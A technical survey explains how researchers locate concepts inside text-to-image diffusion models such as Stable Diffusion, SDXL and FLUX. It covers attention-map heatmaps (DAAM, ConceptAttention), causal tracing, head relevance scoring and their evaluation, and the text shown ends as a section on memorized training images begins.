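# Locating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models: Causal Tracing, Sparse Autoencoders and Attention Maps

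## How a prompt reaches the image and what it means to locate a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. These networks have from several hundred million to many billions of parameters, and training, rather than an engineer, determines which of them encode dresses or the style of Van Gogh. Anyone who wants to delete a style from a model, or work out why it ignores half of a prompt, first has to find where the relevant knowledge is stored.

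Most attempts to locate a concept use three families of methods. Attention maps show how strongly each part of the picture draws on a given word. In causal tracing, researchers copy internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) from one run into another and check which copies change the picture. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are small extra networks that rewrite those activations as a sum of a few learned directions, some of which people can name. Results from the three often conflict, partly because a concept's location means something different in each.

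### From noise to picture

Training starts from a real picture $x_0$ with noise mixed in:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at high $t$ the picture is nearly all noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the noise it predicts, usually a few dozen times. Each pass is called a denoising step, or timestep. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead mix picture and noise along a straight line and predict the direction from one to the other, but this difference matters little for locating a concept.

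In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) compressed each picture into a smaller grid called the latent, ran all the denoising there, and decoded the result into pixels. For a 1024×1024-pixel picture, SDXL uses a 128×128 latent.

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a separate language network that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector per token. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This encoder puts a start token before the prompt and an end token after it, and fills the remaining places with padding. Each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) points out that the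 start token therefore holds no information about the prompt. The end token comes after every word, so it can summarize the whole prompt.

That summary strongly influences the image. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end tokens between pairs of prompts and left the words unchanged. The images tended to match the prompt that the end tokens came from, rather than the one that supplied the words. So the vector at the word "dress" is only one way a dress gets into the image, and sometimes it isn't the main one.

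One more piece of machinery affects nearly every experiment on these models. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with models that draw a picture of a given class, such as a breed of dog. They dropped the class label at random during training, so that the same network learned to denoise both with the label and without it. In text-to-image models the prompt $c$ takes the label's place. At each denoising step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

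$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

The number $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 0$, the formula uses only the prediction with the prompt. Higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety somewhat. If an intervention inside the network shifts only the prediction with the prompt by $\Delta$, the combined prediction shifts by $(1+w)\Delta$, or $7.5\Delta$ at $w = 6.5$. If both predictions shift by $\Delta$, $w$ cancels and the combined prediction also shifts by $\Delta$. Two teams that alter the same layer can therefore measure quite different effects, depending on which passes they changed.

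### The U-Net and cross-attention

Stable Diffusion and SDXL use a U-Net for denoising. Its down blocks shrink the grid in stages, a mid block works at the smallest size, and up blocks enlarge the grid again. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, counted 70 layers of three types in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Residual layers use convolutions to process local patterns and also take in the current step number. Self-attention layers let image positions exchange information across the whole picture. Cross-attention layers bring in the text.

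Cross-attention computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer computes the queries $Q$ from the current noisy image, with one row for each image position. It computes the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text encoder's output, with one row for each prompt token. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^T$ gives a score for every pair of position and token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. A token's attention map is the set of weights that all positions give to that token, laid out over the image.

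A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices for $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. Each word therefore has a separate map for every head in every layer at every denoising step, and the heatmaps in papers are usually averages over many of these maps.

The maps are also coarse. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with no attention at its finest level, two transformer blocks (bundles of self-attention and cross-attention) at the next, and ten at the coarsest. A 128×128 latent therefore gives maps of 64×64 and 32×32, where each cell covers 16×16 or 32×32 pixels of the image. SDXL also feeds a single summary vector of the whole prompt into the network outside the cross-attention layers, and attention maps cannot show information that enters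 this way.

Still, the maps affect the picture. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture of a lemon cake with Google's Imagen model, saved the maps, and forced them onto a second run whose prompt named a different cake. The new cake kept the old one's shape and position. When they used the same random seed without the saved maps, the composition was completely different.

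### Attention is not contribution

A large weight on a token does not mean that the token adds much to the result. What a token adds is its weight times its value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Take an invented case, in which one image position attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
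| "red" | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| "dress" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |

The start token receives four fifths of the attention but contributes the least. "Red" would be almost invisible on an attention map, even though it contributes two thirds as much as "dress".

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about the language model BERT, which gives very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The paper also measured the lengths of the vectors after the layer's final matrix, which is the right place to measure them. It found that weight and length tend to cancel, so BERT gets almost nothing from the separator despite attending heavily to it. The rank correlation between weight and length for the separator was −0.69.

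Something similar probably happens in Stable Diffusion. The memorization study quoted above found that, for images the model had not memorized from its training data, the start token received over 80 percent of cross-attention at every denoising step. Since that token contains no information about the prompt, the remaining attention, less than 20 percent, must be enough to convey the words. The 0.80 in the table is therefore realistic, but the 0.1 is a guess loosely based on the BERT result.

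Comparing lengths isn't enough either, because contributions are vectors and can cancel. If the vector for "red" pointed exactly opposite to the one for "dress", their sum would have length 0.10 instead of 0.50. *Contribution Weights* (2026), a study of Llama language models, therefore multiplies the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output.

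### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

Newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (DiT), a stack of transformer blocks without the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every block adds an update to it. Some of these models keep separate layers for self-attention and cross-attention. Others use joint attention, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. In joint attention, text and image tokens form one sequence, and every token has a query, a key and a value and can attend to every other token. Text and image have separate weight matrices, at least in the early blocks. According to *FreeFlux* (2025), FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks, of which the first 19 keep the matrices separate and the last 38 share them.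 It divides a 1024×1024-pixel image into 4,096 image tokens.

The table of attention weights now has four parts: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. The image-to-text part is the closest to cross-attention, and researchers use it to make their heatmaps, but it differs from cross-attention in two ways.

In a U-Net, each image position's attention weights over the prompt tokens always sum to one, so some token receives weight even when none is relevant. Under joint attention, the weights sum to one over text and image tokens together, so a position can place almost all its weight on other parts of the image. A faint map for "dress" may therefore mean only that the head attended mostly to the image.

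The other difference is that every cross-attention layer of a U-Net receives the same text vectors at every step, while under joint attention the text vectors change from block to block because text tokens also attend to the image. By the fortieth block, the vector that started as "dress" may hold much more than the word. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a large vision-language model that wraps each prompt in a chat template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that even the template's tokens pick up the object's identity from the image side. The text a token came from is therefore a poor guide to what the token holds halfway through such a network.

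### Four meanings of "where"

Take the prompt "a woman in a red dress on a beach", and ask where the dress is.

Locating a concept could mean finding the region of the image where it appears, such as the pixels that show a dress. Attention maps locate concepts in this sense. This works well for objects but much less well for a style, which covers the entire image.

Locating a concept, such as a dress, could mean finding a layer, head or single neuron in the network that changes the dress in the image when altered. Causal tracing looks for components of this kind. A component need not correspond to any region of the image. For example, Basu and colleagues traced several kinds of visual attribute to a single layer of the CLIP text encoder, which processes text rather than images.

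A concept's location could also be a direction in activation space. The activation at any position is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Moving the point in a particular direction might make the output at that position more dress-like. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find such directions. Each direction has a strength at every image position, so an SAE feature (a learned direction together with those strengths) also provides a heatmap. Steering means adding a direction to the activations during generation to change the picture.

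Finally, the location could be a denoising step, the point at which a dress becomes fixed in the image. No family of methods is specific to denoising steps, so researchers apply the other methods at one step at a time or over a range of steps. When Hertz and colleagues injected the attention maps from a bicycle picture at every step while generating from a prompt for a car, the car came out as a bicycle. When they stopped the injection partway, the model could draw a car in roughly the old composition, since the early steps fix the layout. The distribution of attention also changes between steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, tracked the tokens in FLUX.1 that receive the most attention. About 41 percent of them were image tokens in the early steps and 50 percent in the late ones.

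An answer in one of these senses doesn't necessarily apply to the others. In *DreamReader*, a software toolkit for such experiments, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) keep localization, steering and sparse autoencoders as separate workflows, each with its own settings for module and timestep. Even within one sense, the answer can depend on the prompt. They trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. It worked in the down blocks for the prompt "A photo of Simba" and worked best in the up blocks for "A photo of Jack Sparrow".

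### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

The evidence can vary in strength, whichever sense one picks. A component correlates with a concept if its activity rises when or where the concept is present. It is sufficient if inserting its activations into a run that lacks the concept restores the concept, and necessary if removing the component removes the concept. An attention map alone is evidence only of correlation, and so is an SAE feature until someone steers with it or switches it off.

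Sufficiency and necessity often don't go together, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for work on language models. Their example uses logic gates, but it carries over easily to image models. Suppose a dress appears only if one layer brings in the word and another spreads it over the figure. Removing either layer ruins the dress, but restoring just one in a corrupted run does nothing, so an experimenter who only tried restoring would conclude that neither matters. Now suppose that two layers each bring in the word and one would be enough. Restoring either one works, but removing just one changes nothing because the other still brings in the word. Language models do contain such backups, though they tend to be partial. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

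If copying a late layer's activations from a clean run brings the dress back, the information passes through that layer. It may have originated much earlier, though, because those activations depend on all the layers before it. Copying also detects only components that behave differently in the two runs. Copying activations between "a red dress" and "a blue dress" finds the components that handle color, but not those that handle dresses in general, because they do the same thing in both runs.

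Removing activations by setting them to zero can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the dress may then vanish because the whole image has degraded. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing activations with those from another prompt, which tends to keep the network closer to its normal states.

### Scoring the results

These experiments use automatic scores because thousands of pictures are too many to inspect by eye. CLIP score measures the similarity between a picture and a text after CLIP has turned both into vectors in a shared space, and higher means a better match. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and lower means more alike. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is used for heatmaps. It divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together, then averages the result over many cases.

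A CLIP score depends on the text the image is compared with. In the spectacles experiment, the untouched picture of Jack Sparrow scored 0.32 against its prompt. Intervening in the up blocks, where the edit worked best, lowered the score to 0.25, while the less successful interventions left it slightly above 0.32. The prompt never mentioned spectacles, so a successful edit can look like a failure, though some of the drop may also come from damage to the picture.

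CLIP score and LPIPS can also lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) tested whether the most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 are necessary, using 553 prompts. For each head and denoising step, Wu and Summa blocked all attention to the token that received the most. In the middle layer where attention was most concentrated, that token had received about 9.5 percent of the total. Blocking it there changed the CLIP score by −0.0005, with a confidence interval that includes zero. LPIPS, however, showed roughly six times as much change in the images as when they blocked the same number of random tokens. Both scores are needed to show that the most-attended tokens were necessary for producing that particular image but not for matching the prompt.

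An attention head can evidently influence the image even when blocking the token it attends to most has little effect. In FLUX.1 and a second diffusion transformer, Z-Image, several interventions on heavily attended tokens had little effect on the benchmark scores. Interventions on the heads that concentrate their attention on such tokens changed the scores more, on average, than interventions on other heads.

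## Word heatmaps from averaged cross-attention

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that produces one heatmap per word by adding up the word's attention maps from every head, layer and denoising step of Stable Diffusion. The method, called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), became a common baseline for later work.

The word heatmaps use attention weights because the usual ways of tracing an output back to its inputs didn't work well for this model. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel, over all the denoising steps. Changing the prompt slightly and comparing the pictures failed too, because even small changes produced very different images. The model already computes attention weights when it generates a picture.

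### From many maps to one

The maps come in different sizes, since the deeper layers of the U-Net work on coarser grids. DAAM first enlarges each map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in the new pixels smoothly. It then sums them:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\,i,\,h} \tilde F_{t,i,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F_{t,i,h,k}$ is the enlarged map of word $k$ at denoising step $t$, layer $i$ and head $h$. Summing and averaging give the same picture up to a constant factor. To turn the heatmap into a region with a sharp edge, DAAM keeps only the pixels that reach a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the word's peak:

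$$D_k[x,y] \ge \tau \max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y']$$

With $\tau = 0.4$, a pixel belongs to the word's region if its value is at least 40 percent of the highest value in that word's heatmap. Because the threshold is relative to each word's own peak, every word, and even a comma, gets a region however little attention it received.

### The segmentation test

Tang and colleagues tested the heatmaps on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. They generated 512×512-pixel images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 30 denoising steps. One hundred prompts were ordinary captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For another hundred, they randomly swapped nouns between captions to describe nonsensical scenes that were probably absent from the training data. Two annotators then outlined by hand every countable noun that appeared in the images.

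The table gives mIoU in percent, first for nouns among COCO's 80 object classes and then for all nouns. Only the supervised models learned from human-drawn outlines.

| Method | Realistic, 80 classes | Realistic, all nouns | Nonsensical, 80 classes | Nonsensical, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (supervised) | 82.9 | 32.1 | 76.4 | 31.2 |
| QueryInst (supervised) | 80.8 | 31.3 | 78.3 | 35.0 |
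| Mask2Former (supervised) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg (supervised, accepts any noun) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Whole image as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| PiCIE + H (unsupervised) | 31.3 | 25.2 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| STEGO (unsupervised) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |

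The first three models can only label the 80 classes, so DAAM's lead over them on "all nouns" means little. CLIPSeg is a fairer comparison because, like DAAM, it receives the word to look for. It scored about 11 points higher than DAAM on realistic prompts. DAAM's 60.7 is still high for a by-product of image generation, and its score barely fell on the nonsensical prompts, so the heatmaps evidently do more than reproduce familiar scenes.

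The score depends a good deal on the pictures and the object. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, retested DAAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scored 66.2 on pictures generated from prompts of the form "A photograph of a dog", but 48.4 on more complex scenes generated from COCO captions. In those scenes, it scored 83.0 for cats and 22.7 for people.

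Layers also differ in how well their maps follow the object. Tang and colleagues found that the masks kept improving as they added layers and steps. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, who applied some clean-up to their masks, scored 58.2 on the complex scenes with all layers, 57.0 with only the coarsest, 26.2 with only the finest, and 16.1 with only those in between. A good heatmap can therefore include many maps that follow the object poorly.

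### Verbs, adjectives and related nouns

People can't outline "running" in an image as they can a dog, so Tang and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate heatmaps for other parts of speech. Fifty raters scored the heatmaps on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". Those for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". These ratings are weaker evidence than a segmentation score, because a rater may accept the same plausible highlight for more than one word. Tang and colleagues concede that the heatmap for "quickly" might fit "running" just as well.

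They also measured how the regions of grammatically related words overlap, using 1,000 COCO captions. A verb's region tends to cover most of its object's. On average, 75.6 percent of the object's region lay inside the verb's, while only 46.3 percent of the verb's region lay inside the object's. That makes sense, since an action involves more of the scene than the thing acted on. Adjectives also spread beyond the things they describe, with 77.6 percent of the noun's region inside the adjective's and only 62.4 percent of the adjective's inside the noun's. This is more surprising, because "red" in "red dress" describes only the dress. But some overlap is normal, as even unrelated words in the same prompt had an average intersection over union of 47.5 percent.

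Images are often wrong when the heatmaps of two nouns in the prompt overlap. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts that name two things of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", or of different kinds, such as "a cake and a bus". Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the images for similar pairs and 61 percent for dissimilar pairs. The heatmaps of similar nouns also overlapped about twice as much, at 46.7 percent compared with 22.9 percent. At most 36 percent of the images were correct when the overlap was high, compared with more than 70 percent when it was low. We can't tell from these results whether overlapping attention merges the two animals or the model draws a single animal that then matches both words.

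### Reusing the maps in another picture

Prompt-to-Prompt, the editing method from the lemon-cake experiment, gives stronger evidence because it shows how changing the maps affects the picture. Hertz and colleagues kept the attention weights from the first picture, which set how much each position takes from each token, and combined them with the value vectors from the new prompt, which supply the content. When they swapped "lemon" for "pasta", the cake kept its place and shape but was now made of layers of pasta.

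The method also works for a single word. When Hertz and colleagues inserted only the maps for "butterfly" into runs with other prompts, the same butterfly appeared on top of various new objects. In another experiment, they multiplied a word's weights by a number between −2 and 2, which scales the word's contribution everywhere without changing the shape of its map. This let them put more or less snow on a mountain. The evidence is example pictures rather than measured success rates, but it does show that the weights affect the image.

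Cross-attention maps most clearly affect layout. Tang and colleagues used the same technique on "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", fixing all the cross-attention maps and replacing "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey in one case and wooden in the other. Since the maps were identical, the difference must have come from the vectors that the layers passed along. The map for "rusty" covered much of the shed, so the new adjective's value vector probably reached the shed too.

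The maps seem to hold some of the content as well as the layout, so the content isn't only in the value vectors. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to identify a word from its attention map alone, using ten animals and ten colors. Average accuracy across layers ranged from 93 to 98 percent for the five animals reported in the main results, and from 76 to 93 percent for five colors. An outline in the map might explain the result for animals, but not for colors, which have no outline. The map depends on the word's key vector as well as on the image, so the attention weights can retain traces of the word's identity.

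This may explain why Prompt-to-Prompt sometimes blocks the intended edit. When Liu and colleagues carried over the cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. When they carried over only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14, the edits worked and the original structure was preserved. Since both kinds of map can control layout, an experiment that moves the layout by changing one of them doesn't show that the layout is stored only there.

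### Concept tokens in diffusion transformers

DAAM needs separate cross-attention layers and can only map words in the prompt. FLUX uses joint attention, and adding a word to its prompt just to get a map would change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) avoids this by adding tokens that attend to the image without affecting it.

The user lists concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. At every layer, the model uses its own text matrices to compute a query, key and value for each concept token. The concept tokens then attend to the image tokens and to each other. The image and prompt tokens do not attend to the concept tokens, so adding them does not change the picture. The layer updates the concept vectors with the same weights it uses for the prompt and passes them to the next layer. By the later layers, the vector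 for "cat" contains information from the image.

Helbling and colleagues didn't use the attention weights themselves as the heatmap. They compared what the tokens had gathered, that is, the output vectors of the attention operation:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^T)$$

The rows of $o_x$ are the outputs at the image positions, and those of $o_c$ are the outputs at the concept tokens. Multiplying them gives a high score where the outputs for an image position and a concept contain similar information. The softmax normalizes the scores across concepts at each position, so the heatmap for "cat" depends partly on the other concepts on the list. The final heatmap is an average over ten of the later layers.

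They tested the method on photographs with known object outlines, using a faster version of FLUX. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through the network, and compared the heatmaps with the outlines. The mIoU scores, in percent, were:

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
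| Raw cross-attention, FLUX | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |

The gap between the first two rows is the most informative because both use the same model. The outputs probably do better than the weights alone because they also include the values, while the weights don't reflect how much each token contributes. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing value vectors instead of outputs gave 29.68, and letting the concept tokens attend to the image but not to each other gave 61.96.

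These scores measure how well FLUX recognizes an object in an existing photograph, not how it would draw one. A concept token also can't have caused anything in the image, since no image token ever attends to it. ConceptAttention is very good at locating a cat in a picture, but it doesn't directly show which part of the network put the cat there.

### When "carrot" lands on the eggplant

A word's heatmap sometimes highlights the wrong object. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) made DAAM-style heatmaps in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, which studies Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an existing image, tests how well the model predicts that noise under each of several prompts, and chooses the prompt with the smallest error.

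One of their images showed an orange carrot next to a purple eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the heatmap for "carrot" covered the carrot. With "a purple carrot and another object", it moved to the eggplant. At each denoising step, they also measured the ratio of the attention "carrot" drew on the object it named to the attention it drew on the other object. When the prompt used the other object's color, the ratio fell well below one. The pattern was almost the same for images with unnatural colors, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having learned that carrots are orange.

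The likely cause is the text encoder. "Purple" comes before "carrot", so the vector for "carrot" can already contain the color when it reaches the U-Net. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in prompts such as "an orange car", where their classifiers could often predict the color from the map for "car", though accuracy varied widely between colors. The eggplant's position may match "a carrot that is purple" better than the real carrot's position does.

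This heatmap puts the carrot in the wrong place, but it may accurately record which positions drew on the token. The setting is unusual because the prompt contradicts an image that already exists. When the model generates its own picture from "a purple carrot", there may be no eggplant to attract the attention. But the text encoder mixes words before any image is involved, and one of Fathi and colleagues' examples suggests that attributes can end up on the wrong object in a finished picture too. When the model fully reconstructed an image of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock and the table hardly changed.

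### Why a matching map does not identify a component

A heatmap for "dress" can match the dress perfectly without showing which layer produced it, whether the layers' maps are viewed separately or summed. Suppose an early layer put the dress there and a later layer has almost no effect on the picture. Once the dress has begun to form, the image positions inside it contain dress-like features, so their queries in the later layer match the key for "dress". The later layer's map then follows the outline at least as well as the early layer's, even though removing the later layer would leave the dress intact. Separating the heads before averaging gives more detail, but the same problem applies to each head.

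A word can have a good heatmap even if it was never in the prompt. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues saved the image queries from a run with the prompt "monkey with hat walking", then combined them with a key for "mouth". The resulting heatmap picked out the monkey's mouth. The word "mouth" cannot have caused the mouth to appear, since the network never received that word while generating the image. The queries held enough information about the image that a suitable key could be used to locate the mouth.

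The same team also improved mask scores without changing the images. For each class, they used one annotated picture to learn a vector that gave a better map than the class name, which raised DAAM's score on the complex scenes from 48.4 to 66.1. The network had generated the images in the same way, so the gain of about 18 points gives no new information about how it drew them. *AnchorDiff* (2026) relies on the word even less. It uses attention between concept and image only to choose a starting point, then expands the region from there using the image's self-attention.

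Tokens with no meaning can produce good regions too. *Seg4Diff* (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 3 with only padding tokens as the prompt, and individual padding tokens still attended to coherent objects or parts of objects. Tokens from Qwen-Image's chat template, which the user doesn't type, can also attract attention. Such regions show that the network has grouped the image into objects, but not that it got an object's identity from that token.

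Mask scores and interventions can still agree on which layers matter. In Stable Diffusion 3, *Seg4Diff* first examined the vectors inside each layer. In some layers the queries and keys grouped the image by meaning, and in the ninth especially, the text tokens had much longer value vectors than the image tokens. Blurring the attention from image to text in such layers caused visible mismatches with the prompt, while blurring it in other layers changed little. In a later comparison of the layers' maps as masks, the ninth layer's were the best. The blurring supports a causal role for these layers, which mask scores alone could not do. In FLUX.1-dev, *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) ranked all 57 blocks by how well their maps matched object outlines in 100 generated images. The nineteenth block, the last with separate weights for text and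 image, came first. That ranking alone doesn't show whether the block determines where the object goes or its maps reflect a position already set by earlier blocks.

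## Attention heads and neurons tied to particular concepts

Ranking whole blocks or layers hides differences between the attention heads inside them. Stable Diffusion v1 has 128 cross-attention heads (16 layers of 8), and some respond far more to animals or materials than others do. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored every head for its relevance to each concept in a list, then tested the scores by interfering with the heads.

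### Head relevance vectors

The list had 34 broad concepts, such as Animals, Color, Material and Weather Conditions. The language model GPT-4o supplied ten words for each, including "wood", "glass" and "leather" for Material. Park and colleagues then generated 2,100 images from a wide range of prompts and made the concepts compete for each head while the images were forming. For one head at one denoising step, a round of the competition goes as follows:

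1. Draw one word at random for each concept, which gives 34 words.
2. Turn each word into a key, using the text encoder and the head's own key matrix.
3. Compare the head's current image queries with the 34 keys. The softmax gives one attention map per concept.
4. Average each map over the image. The concept with the highest average wins, and its count for this head rises by one.

With 50 denoising steps per image, each head goes through 105,000 rounds. A concept's head relevance vector is the list of its 128 counts, scaled so that they sum to 128. A value of 1 is therefore average, and a value of 3 means that the head's count for the concept is three times the average.

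Counting only the highest-scoring concept treats all heads equally. Before the softmax, scores were about eight times larger in the strongest head than in the weakest. Large scores make the softmax put nearly all its weight on one concept, so adding up the attention weights would have let a few heads dominate the vectors.

The competing words are not in the prompt and do not affect the image. A high count means that a head's queries tend to match the keys for animal words, which shows only a correlation.

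### Weakening the heads in order

To test whether the scores also predict what a head does, Park and colleagues weakened the heads one after another, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. They multiplied each head's attention to the words of the prompt by −2 at every denoising step and left its attention to the start, end and padding tokens unchanged. In one picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads for Material. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71.

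They repeated the test for nine concepts and tracked the CLIP score between the images and the concept words. The score fell faster when they started with the most relevant heads than when they started with the least relevant. They measured the area between the curves for these two orders, then did the same for random orders and their reverses as a control. Over six concepts, the area averaged 10.12 for the relevance order and 0.62 for three random orders. The margin was less convincing for Material, where the relevance order scored 6.63 and one of the random orders reached 5.85.

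A factor of −2 is a stronger intervention than switching a head off, because the head then subtracts twice what it would normally add for each word. Park and colleagues report that weakening works well with factors below zero. The test therefore shows that these heads can remove a concept from the picture, but not that they are needed to produce it. It also can't show that a head determines which object appears, which would require copying the head's output from one run into another.

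SDXL has about 1,300 cross-attention heads, and ranking them by relevance worked there too. A sofa disappeared after the 211 heads most relevant to Furniture were suppressed, but it survived until 711 were suppressed when the least relevant went first. The 211 heads are more than "a few", since they make up 16 percent of the total, compared with 9 percent in the copper example.

The most persuasive SDXL example tests two concepts in one picture. For the prompt "a plastic car melting", Park and colleagues added a concept for physical and chemical processes and recomputed the vectors. Weakening the heads for that concept removed the melting before the car, while weakening the heads for Vehicles removed the car first and left the melting. General damage to the image would not produce this reversal. The separation was imperfect, though, because weakening the heads for melting also degraded the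 plastic look early on.

The method failed for facial expressions. SDXL drew the expressions correctly, but weakening the most relevant heads first made no meaningful difference compared with the reverse order. The concept words, from "laughing" to "disgusted", may have been too varied, or expressions may not depend on particular heads.

Where the vectors work, they are precise enough to correct misread prompts. Stable Diffusion often draws lavender flowers when asked for "a vase in lavender color". In each head, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention to "lavender" by twice the head's relevance to Color minus its relevance to Plants. Across ten such prompts, the share of images that human raters judged to be misinterpreted fell from 63.0 to 15.9 percent. The fix did not always produce the right meaning. For "a single rusted nut", it removed the edible nut, but the model failed to draw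 the metal one.

### Averaging only the relevant heads

If some heads specialize in animals, their maps might outline animals better than an average over all heads, which is what DAAM uses. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tested this on 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They averaged the maps of the 30 most relevant heads and compared the result with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation system. The mIoU scores, in percent, were:

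| Heads averaged | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The gain over DAAM at the best threshold is just over two points, and it is fragile. The team chose to use 30 heads based on the same 100 pictures, and with 20 heads the method did worse than DAAM at every threshold. That is odd if the ranking is right, because the top 20 heads should be the most animal-specific.

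The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, at 16 points for τ = 0.4. Some of it may come from the heads' layers, since maps from the coarsest layers follow objects far better than those from the finest. Thirty heads chosen at random from the same layers would have been a useful comparison. Even the least relevant heads reached 66.5 percent at the lowest threshold, so a head evidently doesn't need to specialize in animals to outline one.

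Selecting heads may be more useful for separating meanings than for sharpening outlines. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from the Animals heads covered only the animal, the map from the Electronics heads covered only the device, and DAAM's map covered both. In this single example, the same word matched two different objects in different heads, which the overall average does not show.

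### Memorized images as a test

It is much easier to check whether a network has lost a memorized training image than whether it has lost a concept as loosely defined as "animals". For some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces the original image almost exactly from any random seed. If particular components store that image, disabling them should permanently stop the model from reproducing it.

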